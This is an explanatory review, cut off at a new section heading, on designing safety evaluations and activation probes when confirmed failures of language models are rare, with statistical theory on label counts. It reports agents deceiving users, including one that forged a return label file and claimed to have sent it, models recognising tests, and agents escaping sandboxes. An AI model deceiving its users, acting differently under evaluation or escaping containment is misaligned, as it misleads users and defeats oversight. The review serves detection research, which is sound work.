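# Building safety evaluations and probes when labelled failures are scarce

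## The problem of rare failures and the terms used to discuss it

Developers test large language models before release, and monitor them afterwards, for failures that could do harm, such as deceiving a user, sabotaging a task or helping with a weapon. A *safety evaluation* is a set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which developers use to find out whether and how often a model fails. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing text to score one property, such as whether the model is lying. A probe learns from examples of the failure, and the designers of an evaluation need such examples to check that their scoring rule detects it. A developer can collect thousands of ordinary transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) but may have only a handful of confirmed failures.

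### An evaluation and a probe at work

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents tell their users the truth about what they have done. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns by calling tools, here simulated email, shopping and music services. The evaluation has 477 versions of everyday tasks, each of which puts the agent under some pressure, such as a notice from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a cap on queries. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run scored higher on task completion, so a scoring rule for honesty has to compare the agent's report with the log of what the tools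 returned.

GPT-6 Astra was deceptive in 7 of the 405 runs that the scoring could settle, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 10 of 466 and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. All of these runs put the model under deliberate pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro was deceptive in 114 of 459, so failures are not scarce for every model. A language model judged each run by voting three times, so these are judged failures rather than confirmed ones, which take more work to establish.

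The probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who wanted a tool for seeing what the middle layers of a neural network contribute. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own vector of numbers, and these numbers are the model's *activations*. Suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates. A *linear probe* multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

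$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{4096}x_{4096} + b$$

A fixed function, the sigmoid, then maps $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that number into a decision. For example, if there were three coordinates instead of 4,096, with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and a bias of −0.2, then $s$ would be 0.6 and the sigmoid would give about 0.65. That would raise an alarm if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9. Training finds weights and a bias that push the scores of known failures (the *positive examples*) towards 1 and those of ordinary behaviour (the *negative examples*) towards 0.

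A transcript has many tokens and so many vectors, which the designer has to decide how to combine. Zhang and colleagues take the highest token score in the whole run. The standard linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens, which can obscure a short incriminating passage in a long text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues use probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks because checking every conversation with a second language model of similar size could double the cost. A probe adds only a small calculation, since it reuses activations that the monitored model already computed to produce its answer. Google DeepMind has put probes of this kind into the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

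### Why confirmed failures are scarce

Training removes most of a model's failures, and where it works, developers have few examples left to learn from. But Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note that a model with a clean record might still misbehave, either rarely or only when it believes that nobody will catch it. Developers cannot tell from clean transcripts alone whether this is happening or training has worked.

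Models seldom deceive unprompted, so researchers who want to study lies have to provoke them. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the speaker has reason to know is false. They ran deception games, told models to lie, or gave a model a long history of disreputable behaviour and let it write the next turn. Text is *on-policy* if the monitored model produced it by itself, and *off-policy* if somebody else wrote it or researchers forced it on the model. Nearly all of this collection is off-policy for the models the team later probed.

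Other failures are too rare to show up in most tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in 100,000 leads to a failure, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a million queries in deployment should produce around ten failures. The same query can also produce different answers on different tries. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the failure. It reports that this probability is small but above zero for many queries, including jailbreak attempts that the model almost always refuses.

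OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months and tens of millions of task records. About 1,000 conversations, many of them staged by OpenAI's own testers, set off moderate alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level of severity, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Failures do occur, though, and Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their sandboxes, broke into companies' systems or tried to mislead people.

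Tests may also fail to elicit behaviour that a model shows elsewhere. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) criticises most pre-release evaluations for covering too little, not resembling real use and being recognisable as tests. Models do recognise tests, according to a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

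It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. When Anthropic adjusted the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it talked less about tests, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios staged to tempt it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this result as a warning. However, Donnelly and colleagues mention an experiment on openly available reasoning models in which inserting or deleting remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

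Confirming a suspected case of deception is also laborious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares it to working out why a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be fooling its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. Telling which requires watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. With a language model, an investigator runs closely related versions of the prompt and checks whether the behaviour follows what the model appears to believe. This can take an expert a long time for a single transcript, and researchers still dispute which cases count as deception.

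### Three kinds of scarcity

A team may have *few labels of either class*, say 20 failures and 20 ordinary transcripts, because labelling is expensive. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that most earlier work on probes with little data either simulated this scarcity by cutting both classes equally or used a mild imbalance with 5% positives.

They study the case of few positives among many negatives, which they call "few vs. thousands". AI developers are usually in this position, which is better than having the same number of failures and equally few negatives. Thousands of ordinary transcripts show how activations vary when nothing is wrong, so a probe can learn to discount that variation. Results from balanced experiments may therefore understate what a developer could do.

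A team with *no positives at all*, as for Claude Opus 5 in AgentDecept, has to use failures from another model, look for anything unusual, or create the missing examples. It can create them with a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to show a failure so that they can study it. Test recognition leaves no reliable trace, so Donnelly and colleagues trained a model organism to put the sign § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, which gave them a label for each prompt.

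One dataset can contain more than one of these situations. AgentDecept has many examples of deception but almost none of one subtype, equivocation, which means evasive wording about a problem the agent had already noticed. Of the 414 runs across all nine models that the judge assigned a type of deception, it classed 343 as outright false claims, 69 as concealment and 2 as equivocation. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write additional deceptive and honest dialogues for the two rarer types, using 12 templates.

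### Three kinds of feature for one task

A feature is a measurement that a classifier takes as input. Suppose the task is to decide whether an assistant lied in a transcript.

*Hand-designed features* are measurements that people choose using knowledge of the domain, before they see any labels. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) wrote 48 yes/no questions to put to a model after a suspected lie, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. They asked each question separately from the same point in the conversation, recorded the answers as ones and zeros, and fitted a logistic regression, which uses the same weighted sum as a linear probe. They used the labels to set the 48 weights, not to choose the questions.

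*Learned features* are representations that a network acquired in training, and a language model's activations are the main example. Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question like "Did you respond truthfully?", write the model's reply themselves, and give the activations from that exchange to a probe. No one chose what each coordinate of these activations represents, and a given coordinate may well represent nothing that a person could name.

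A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to represent activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognisable concepts better than raw coordinates do. To detect dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Tyagi and Heimersheim used a dictionary with around 121 features active at a time, kept the 1,024 features whose average values differed most between dishonest and honest answers, and trained a linear probe on those. Selecting those features required labels, however, and with only one or two positives the selection depends on the peculiarities of one or two transcripts.

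### Scoring a detector

*AUROC* is the probability that a detector scores a random positive higher than a random negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures performance across all thresholds, but a team using a detector has to pick one threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. *Recall at a fixed false positive rate* is the share of failures the detector catches when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a stated share of negatives, often 1%.

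A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most failures at a low false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Gemini models through an openly available model and trained a probe on its activations to spot false claims. On 37 positive and 295 negative runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 positive runs at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. They set these rates per turn, and the agents' runs average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs.

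The *base rate* is the share of all cases in use that are failures. It doesn't affect AUROC or recall, but it largely determines whether a detector's alarms are worth reviewing. Suppose a detector with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate runs on 10,000 transcripts. At a base rate of one in 1,000, it catches 5 of the 10 failures and raises about 100 false alarms. At a base rate of one in 10,000, roughly one alarm in 200 is real. Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of data. OpenAI used at least about 200,000 conversations per model to estimate how often 19 categories of misbehaviour occur in production.

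### A team with eight failures

Suppose a team has 8 confirmed failures and 10,000 transcripts labelled ordinary, with an activation vector of 4,096 coordinates for each. The team can't read the base rate from these counts, because people went looking for the eight failures. Williams and colleagues distinguish between collecting enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them. This team has solved only the first problem, so some of its 10,000 ordinary transcripts may be failures that nobody noticed. Each confirmed failure it sets aside for testing also leaves one fewer for training.

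The team's central choice is between a small set of designed features and a large set of learned ones. Eight failures can partly determine the weights for 48 designed measurements, but those measurements may miss the signal altogether. For example, a count of claims contradicted by the tool log would catch the forged return label, but it would miss an agent that truthfully lists the songs it added and leaves out the removals it abandoned. The 4,096 activations probably contain more of what the team needs, including things nobody thought to measure. But the team needs labels to locate it, and eight failures are few for that because many different settings of the weights will separate them from the other cases, sometimes using a topic or writing style that the eight happen to share.

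Several kinds of evidence bear on this choice. Learning theory describes how the number of labels needed depends on the number of features, and researchers in other fields have compared designed features with learned ones. In AI safety, researchers have varied the number of labelled failures given to a probe, replaced raw activations with dictionary entries or designed measurements, and manufactured failures to train on. Developers have reported how their detectors performed in use. Statistical work covers how to test a detector on a few disputed cases and how to estimate the rate of a failure that has hardly ever occurred.

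## Theory: how many labels a set of features needs

Suppose the team with eight failures trains a linear probe on all 4,096 activations, and the probe perfectly separates those eight from the 10,000 ordinary transcripts. Learning theory explains why this is very weak evidence that the probe will detect new failures. It also shows roughly how many failures the team would need before the activations work better than a short list of designed features.

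### Perfect scores on the training data

Take three points on a sheet of paper that do not all lie on one line. Each can be positive or negative, which makes eight possible labellings, and for every one of them some straight line has the positives on one side and the negatives on the other. Four points have 16 labellings, and lines can separate at most 14 of them. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out the general rule. If $N$ points in $d$ dimensions are in *general position*, meaning that they have no special alignments such as three points on a line, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

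$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

When $N$ is at most $d+1$, this equals $2^N$, the total number of possible labellings. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can therefore separate up to 4,097 transcripts perfectly, whatever their labels. If the team trained a probe on its eight failures and 4,000 ordinary transcripts, it could get a perfect score on them even if it had picked the "failures" at random.

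Cover's guarantee no longer holds when the team uses all 10,008 transcripts, and a flat boundary can separate almost none of the $2^{10008}$ labellings. But nearly all of those labellings split the transcripts almost evenly, and a labelling with only eight positives is much easier to separate. For example, if the activations are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a probe can use the sum of eight randomly chosen transcripts' vectors as its weights. Each of the eight then scores about 4,096, nearly all of it from the dot product of its vector with itself. The other 10,000 score around 0 with a standard deviation of about 181, so the highest of them reaches roughly 700. The probe separates the eight by a wide margin although they have nothing in common, so only scores on failures that the team kept out of training are evidence that a probe has learned anything.

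*Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, objects that Cover's argument treats all labellings as equally probable, which real labellings are not, and that error bounds based on similar reasoning require impractically large samples. That is a good reason not to use the count to predict that a probe will fail. Real failures probably share something that a probe may find, but the perfect training score doesn't show whether it has.

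### The cost of each extra feature

The easiest linear probe to analyse is the *mean-difference classifier*, whose weights are the average feature vector of the failures minus that of the ordinary transcripts. Assume for now that, within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so the classes differ only in their means. Let $\delta$ be the vector of true differences between the class means, with one entry for each of the $d$ features. Let $\Delta$ be its Euclidean length, which is the true distance between the classes in standard deviations.

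The team has to estimate $\delta$ from $n_+$ failures and $n_-$ ordinary transcripts. Each entry of its estimate has a random error with variance $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$, so the weights $w$ equal $\delta$ plus a vector of these errors.

Now draw one new failure and one new ordinary transcript. The failure scores higher by about $\Delta^2$ on average, because the errors are as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. The gap also varies from pair to pair, with variance $2|w|^2$. The squared length $|w|^2$ is about $\Delta^2 + d(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$, since the errors accumulate over all $d$ features. AUROC is the probability that the gap is positive, which gives

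$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta^2 + d\,(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. A useless feature adds nothing to the top of the fraction but still adds its error to the bottom.

To compare the team's two options, suppose the 4,096 activations have a true separation of $\Delta = 4$ and a set of 20 designed features has $\Delta = 1.5$. These values are assumptions, chosen so that the activations hold much more information. With 10,000 ordinary transcripts, the formula gives:

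| Confirmed failures | AUROC, 4,096 activations | AUROC, 20 designed features | Recall at 1% false positives, activations | Recall at 1% false positives, designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 2% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 5% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 42% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 89% | 20% |

The designed features do better with eight failures, the two sets are about level with 30, and the activations are clearly better with 100. By then the designed set has nearly reached 0.86, the most it could achieve even with perfect weights. The figures for eight failures would vary by a few hundredths depending on which eight were drawn. The recall columns, which use the same normal model, suggest that neither probe is much use with eight failures, since the better one catches only one failure in ten.

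The crossover depends heavily on the assumed separations. If the designed features had $\Delta = 2$, the activations would need about 80 failures to match them. If the designed features had $\Delta = 1$, the activations would perform better from the first failure onward.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, derived a formula for the error rate of this kind of classifier, and it has the same noise term as the formula above. Theirs has a 2 where the one above has $\sqrt{2}$, because they compare a new case with a threshold, while AUROC compares it with a case from the other class. They also assume classes of comparable size, but the classes here have eight and 10,000 cases.

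The formula also has a term for unequal class sizes, which matters here if the threshold is placed midway between the two estimated class averages. With 4,096 features, the average of eight failures lies about 23 standard deviations from the true average for failures, in a random direction. A new failure doesn't share that error, so it nearly always falls on the ordinary side of the midpoint and the classifier misses it. With the 20 designed features, the classifier would miss about half of failures. The team can avoid this by instead setting the threshold from the scores of held-out ordinary transcripts, of which it has plenty.

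### What extra negatives buy

The formula depends on the two class sizes only through the sum $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$, which is $2/n$ when each class has $n$ examples. Adding unlimited negatives (ordinary transcripts) reduces the sum to $1/n$, and so does doubling both classes. Unlimited negatives therefore help a mean-difference classifier exactly as much as doubling the data if the classes start out equal, and less than that if negatives already outnumber positives.

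With eight failures and eight ordinary transcripts, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.64 for the activations and 0.72 for the designed features. These rise to 0.68 and 0.76 with 80 ordinary transcripts, and to 0.69 and 0.77 with 10,000. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first few dozen added transcripts. This calculation only counts how ordinary transcripts improve the estimate of the class averages. They can also be used to estimate how the activations vary together, which the mean-difference classifier ignores.

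### Choosing features with few labels

If most of the 4,096 activations are useless for the task, the team could try dropping them. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) argues for this because the signal stops growing once the classifier has all the useful features, while the penalty for using all $p$ features grows with $\sqrt{p}$.

Fan and Fan simulated this with 4,500 features, about 90 of which differed between the classes, most of them only slightly. They trained on 30 examples of each class. A classifier that used all the features got 25% of new cases wrong. They ranked the features by a t-statistic, which divides the difference between the class averages by its standard error, and used a formula to decide how many to keep. Keeping about 30 features on average cut the error to 1.5%. On real data from 72 leukaemia patients, they trained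 on 38 samples, kept 11 of 7,129 genes and misclassified 1 of the 34 test samples. The method did less well on prostate tumours, where it kept two genes and misclassified 9 of 34 test samples.

Selection can only find features whose differences are larger than chance would produce. With eight failures, the observed difference for a useless feature has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the largest of 4,096 such differences will be around 1.3. If the true separation of 4 lay in four activations, each would differ by 2 and the team would probably find them. If it were spread evenly over all 4,096, each would differ by only 0.06, and no ranking could pick them out. One reason to try sparse autoencoders is that their dictionaries might concentrate a failure's signal in a few entries.

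A *penalty* limits the weights less abruptly. Logistic regression finds the weights that maximise the log probability of the labels, and a penalty subtracts from this an amount that grows with the size of the weights. An L2 penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which shrinks all of them. An L1 penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so fitting the model also selects features.

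*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) showed that L1 and L2 regularization can need very different numbers of labels. If a small number of features is enough to predict the label well, the number of examples needed with an L1 penalty grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. Going from 20 features to 4,096 multiplies the logarithm by 2.8, whereas a linear requirement would grow by a factor of 205. The proof leaves out the constants, so the team cannot use it to tell whether eight failures, or 80, are enough.

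L2-penalised logistic regression is *rotationally invariant*, meaning that its predictions stay the same if someone rotates the whole dataset around the origin. It has this property because rotation does not change the length of the weight vector. Support vector machines with the usual kernels are also rotationally invariant, as are neural networks trained in the standard way from suitably random starting weights. Ng proved that for any such method, there is a problem with just one relevant feature that still takes a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of features, because the method treats the original axes like any other directions.

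Ng ran simulations with 100 examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. With the L1 penalty, the error hardly rose as he added irrelevant features, while with L2 it quickly approached 50%. L1 also did better when three features were relevant and when relevance fell off exponentially from one feature to the next.

A probe may not meet these conditions, which favour L1. The theorem about L2 concerns the worst case, and L1's advantage depends on the signal lying along a few of the original axes. Nobody chose the axes of a model's activations, so a property like deception may lie along a direction that mixes thousands of them, leaving few axes for L1 to discard. Zou writes in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, may also do badly when features greatly outnumber examples or are highly correlated.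 Both conditions are plausible for activations.

An L2 penalty is the safer choice when many coordinates each carry a little of the signal. As the penalty gets stronger, the direction of the weights approaches that of the mean difference, so the formula for the mean-difference classifier is also a rough guide to a heavily penalised probe. Ng also notes that support vector machines can work in very high dimensions if the gap between the classes is large compared with the overall spread of the data. In the terms used here, a large enough $\Delta$ can make up for a large $d$.

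### When features move together

Real activations are correlated, because many of them respond to the same topic, language or style. This changes the calculation. Let $\Sigma$ be the *covariance matrix*, a table that records how each pair of features varies together. For a mean-difference classifier, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)\,(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)}}\right)$$

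Here $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$ measures how much transcripts vary along the direction that separates the classes, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is the sum of the squared entries in the table. For independent features with variance 1, the two terms reduce to $\Delta^2$ and $d$.

In an extreme case, the 4,096 activations might be about 41 copies each of 100 independent signals. The estimation errors repeat too, so the classifier does exactly as well as it would with 100 features, and the activations have an *effective dimension* of 100. If those 100 signals have a separation of 4, eight failures give an AUROC of 0.98. With 1,000 independent signals and the same separation, the AUROC would be 0.83. Activations with an effective dimension below about 1,800 would beat the 20 designed features at eight failures. The crossover for learned features may therefore come at far fewer than 30 failures.

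Correlation can also hurt if transcripts vary little in the direction of the failure's signal and the estimation error is concentrated in directions where they vary a lot. For instance, if most of the eight failures happened on shopping tasks, the average failure would differ from the average ordinary transcript mainly in topic, and the mean-difference classifier would score transcripts more on shopping than on deception. Fan and Fan's guarantee also gets weaker as correlation grows, because they divide the signal by the square root of the correlation matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the features move together.

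Other assumptions fail too. Eight failures from variants of one task provide less information than eight independent ones. Outright lies and concealment may differ from ordinary behaviour in different directions, and then a single $\delta$ would describe neither. Undetected failures among the negatives matter much less, because ten among 10,000 would shift the ordinary average by a thousandth of the true difference.

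### Correcting for correlation

*Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced, uses the covariance matrix to discount variation that has nothing to do with the label. Its weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\bar{x}_+ - \bar{x}_-)$$

where $\bar{x}_+$ and $\bar{x}_-$ are the two class averages. Suppose one activation responds to both topic and deception, and a second responds to topic alone. Both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and deception raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. With unlimited data, the mean-difference classifier uses only the first activation and gets an AUROC of 0.76. LDA subtracts 0.9 times the second from the first, which removes most of the variation due to topic, and reaches 0.95. The second activation is useful even though its average is the same in both classes, so a selection rule based on t-statistics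 would have thrown it away.

*Nonparametric empirical Bayes and maximum likelihood estimation for high-dimensional data analysis* (2014) explains that LDA is the best possible classifier if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the team knows the averages and the covariance exactly. In practice the team has to estimate the covariance matrix, which has over eight million distinct entries for 4,096 features. If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse. According to *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022), Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that LDA's error rate approaches 50% as the number of features per example grows. They also found that ignoring correlations between features worked better in that setting. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010)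 cites a similar result for gene data.

A developer with thousands of ordinary transcripts is in a better position than these results suggest. If failures vary in roughly the same way as ordinary transcripts, the team can estimate $\Sigma$ from the negatives alone. It has 10,000 of them for 4,096 features, which is enough for an inverse to exist but leaves the inverse noisy. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which blends the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with a simpler matrix, such as the identity matrix $I$:

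$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\hat\Sigma + \lambda I$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the mean-difference classifier, and setting it to 0 gives full LDA. According to the 2014 paper, choosing this kind of setting often requires time-consuming cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. With eight failures, four-fold cross-validation would also give erratic results, because each test fold would contain only two failures. But the team can choose $\lambda$ without using any failures, by checking how well the blended matrix describes held-out ordinary transcripts.

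Shrunken LDA is most likely to help when negatives are plentiful and the eight failures share irrelevant traits that also vary among ordinary transcripts. If the true difference lies along a principal axis of the covariance, LDA and the mean difference point the same way once the class averages are known exactly, so LDA's covariance correction gains nothing. With only eight failures, though, the estimated difference also has errors along the other axes, and these are largest where transcripts vary most. LDA reduces these errors by giving less weight to high-variance axes, so it can still help a great deal if the signal lies along an axis on which transcripts vary little. If they vary a lot along that axis, LDA gives the signal less weight too and can do worse than the mean difference.

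### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

The classifiers so far come from two families. A *generative* classifier models what each class looks like and uses that to find the most probable class for a new case. A *discriminative* classifier, such as logistic regression, models only the probability of the label given the features. *Naive Bayes* is a generative classifier that assumes the features are independent within each class. If the features are also normally distributed with variance 1 within each class, its weights are the same as those of the mean-difference classifier.

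*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) argues that the choice between logistic regression and naive Bayes should depend on the amount of training data. With unlimited examples, logistic regression does at least as well, because it finds the best linear boundary and naive Bayes may not. But to get close to its final error, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, while naive Bayes needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of the number of features, though its final error is usually higher. Naive Bayes should therefore do better at first and logistic regression should overtake it as examples are added. Experiments on 15 standard datasets mostly showed this pattern, although on a few small ones logistic regression never caught up.

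Fan and Fan found that a classifier of the same kind can do no better than guessing when there are many features. This seems to conflict with Ng and Jordan's result, but the two papers make different assumptions about the signal. Ng and Jordan's logarithm depends on a fixed share of the features being relevant, each by at least some fixed amount. $\Delta^2$ then grows in proportion to $d$, faster than the noise, so extra features help. Fan and Fan consider signals concentrated in a few features, so most added features bring only noise. Which case applies to a model's activations is an empirical question. Ng and Jordan also assume that neither class is rare, so for the team with eight failures, the number of failures has to be large enough, whatever the total number of labels.

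Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that the two regimes are reliable. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a closer test for probes. It compared naive Bayes and logistic regression on features from seven frozen, pretrained vision models, using two image datasets, one with 10 classes and one with 100. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but it beat logistic regression at small sample sizes and lost to it at larger ones in only eight of the 14.

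Those eight were all six combinations that used the three models trained on images with labels or captions, and only two of the eight combinations that used models trained on images alone. Language models mostly learn from raw text without labels, which makes them more like the second group, so these results only weakly support using naive Bayes on language model activations. Zheng and colleagues also used balanced classes, so they did not test a handful of positives against thousands of negatives.

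*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still predicts that naive Bayes will beat logistic regression only on small samples. For a team with eight failures, the mean difference is a sensible baseline because it has no settings to tune, so the team doesn't have to set aside failures for tuning. If a penalised logistic regression can't beat this baseline on held-out failures, it has probably overfitted the eight.

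### Class weights and rare events

Logistic regression has further problems when one class is rare. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied them for political scientists who wanted to predict wars. In one dataset, only 1,042 of the 303,814 observations of pairs of countries were of pairs at war.

They showed that logistic regression gives rare events probabilities that are too low. With few events, the lowest value a feature takes among them is usually well above the lowest value it could take, so the fitted boundary ends up too close to the events. For a simplified model with one feature, they estimate the bias in the constant term as

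$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of the event and $n$ the number of cases. When events are rare this is close to $-1/(2n_+)$. Eight failures give a bias of about −0.06, which lowers the estimated probability of a failure by about 6% of its value. Collecting more negatives does not remove the bias. Still, it is a minor problem for a team that is trying to find one direction among 4,096.

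King and Zeng also explain why failures are more informative than ordinary cases. A case with estimated probability $\pi$ contributes information in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.16 at a probability of 0.2 but only 0.001 at 0.001. They recommend using every event, and every non-event too if collecting them costs nothing. If non-events are expensive, they would seldom collect more than two to five per event. This limit could apply to designed features that take a person an hour per transcript to measure. It is roughly consistent with the mean-difference formula, since with five negatives per failure the error variance is only 20% higher than with unlimited negatives.

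A team that trains on such a sample gets probabilities that suit the sample and not deployment. To correct them, King and Zeng subtract

$$\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\right)\left(\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right)\right]$$

from the constant term, where $\tau$ is the base rate and $\bar y$ the share of failures in the training sample. With eight failures and 40 ordinary transcripts, and a base rate of one in 10,000, the correction is 7.6. A transcript to which the probe gave a probability of 0.5 drops to 0.0005. The correction is the same for every transcript, so it leaves their ranking, the AUROC and the recall at a fixed false positive rate unchanged. It matters when the team wants to read a score as a probability.

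*Class weights* are another way to adjust, but the term covers two opposite practices. When events are overrepresented in a sample, King and Zeng give each one less weight to bring the sample back towards the true proportions. Machine-learning practitioners often give the rare class extra weight instead, so that both classes count equally in total. With eight failures and 10,000 negatives, each failure would then count 1,250 times as much as a negative. This can stop a penalised probe from fitting mainly the negatives. But it adds no information, because the probe is still trained on the same eight failures, and their peculiarities get the same extra weight.

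Ordinary logistic regression also breaks down when the training data are perfectly separable, as they nearly always are here. Once some set of weights separates the classes, doubling those weights makes the labels more probable still, so the best weights are infinite. The statistician David Firth proposed a penalty in 1993 that keeps them finite. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data fix the weights:

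$$\ln L^*(\beta) = \ln L(\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det I(\beta)$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $\beta$ the weights and $I(\beta)$ the information matrix. King and Zeng found that Firth's method nearly always gave answers within half a percent of their own bias correction, and that it also works under perfect separation. Allison, in *logistic regression for rare events*, suggests that a case could be made for always using penalised likelihood of this kind, since it takes almost no extra computing time. It suits a regression on 20 designed features. With more features than examples the information matrix has a determinant of zero and the penalty is undefined, so a probe on thousands of activations needs an L2 penalty or some other strong constraint.

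These corrections can't fix a badly chosen sample. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer cases from a hospital and its healthy controls from the general population. The two groups also differ in how readily they seek care and which tests they had, and a regression may pick up those differences. A safety team makes the same mistake if its eight failures come from staged tests and its 10,000 ordinary transcripts come from real users, because the probe may learn to detect staged tests rather than failures. King and Zeng would choose controls from people who had the same cancer test and turned out to be healthy. The team can similarly use honest runs from the same staged tests as negatives.

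### The unknown separation

Theory gives the number of labels needed for a given separation $\Delta$, but $\Delta$ itself can't be derived from theory for deception, sabotage or any other failure. It varies with the model, the layer, the type of failure and the set of features, and it affects the number of labels more than anything else in the formula. To reach an AUROC of 0.9 from 4,096 independent activations with unlimited negatives, the team would need about 12 failures if $\Delta$ were 6, 66 if it were 4, 260 if it were 3 and 4,700 if it were 2.

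The team can't measure $\Delta$ well with eight failures either. If the true value is 4, the distance between its two estimated class averages will be about 23, nearly all of it noise. Subtracting the expected noise from the squared distance gives an estimate of $\Delta^2$ that averages 16, but with a standard deviation of about 12. Estimates within one standard deviation of that average put $\Delta$ between about 2 and 5, so the number of failures needed for an AUROC of 0.9 could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 3,000.

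## Comparisons from other fields: hand-designed against learned features

Theory leaves open how well features separate failures from ordinary behaviour. Researchers who classify heartbeats, photographs or database records can measure how well features separate the classes in their own tasks, because they have enough labels to hold some back for testing. In their experiments, hand-designed features have done well against representations learned from a limited set of labelled examples, but much worse against features from a network pretrained on other data.

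### Thousands of measurements for time series

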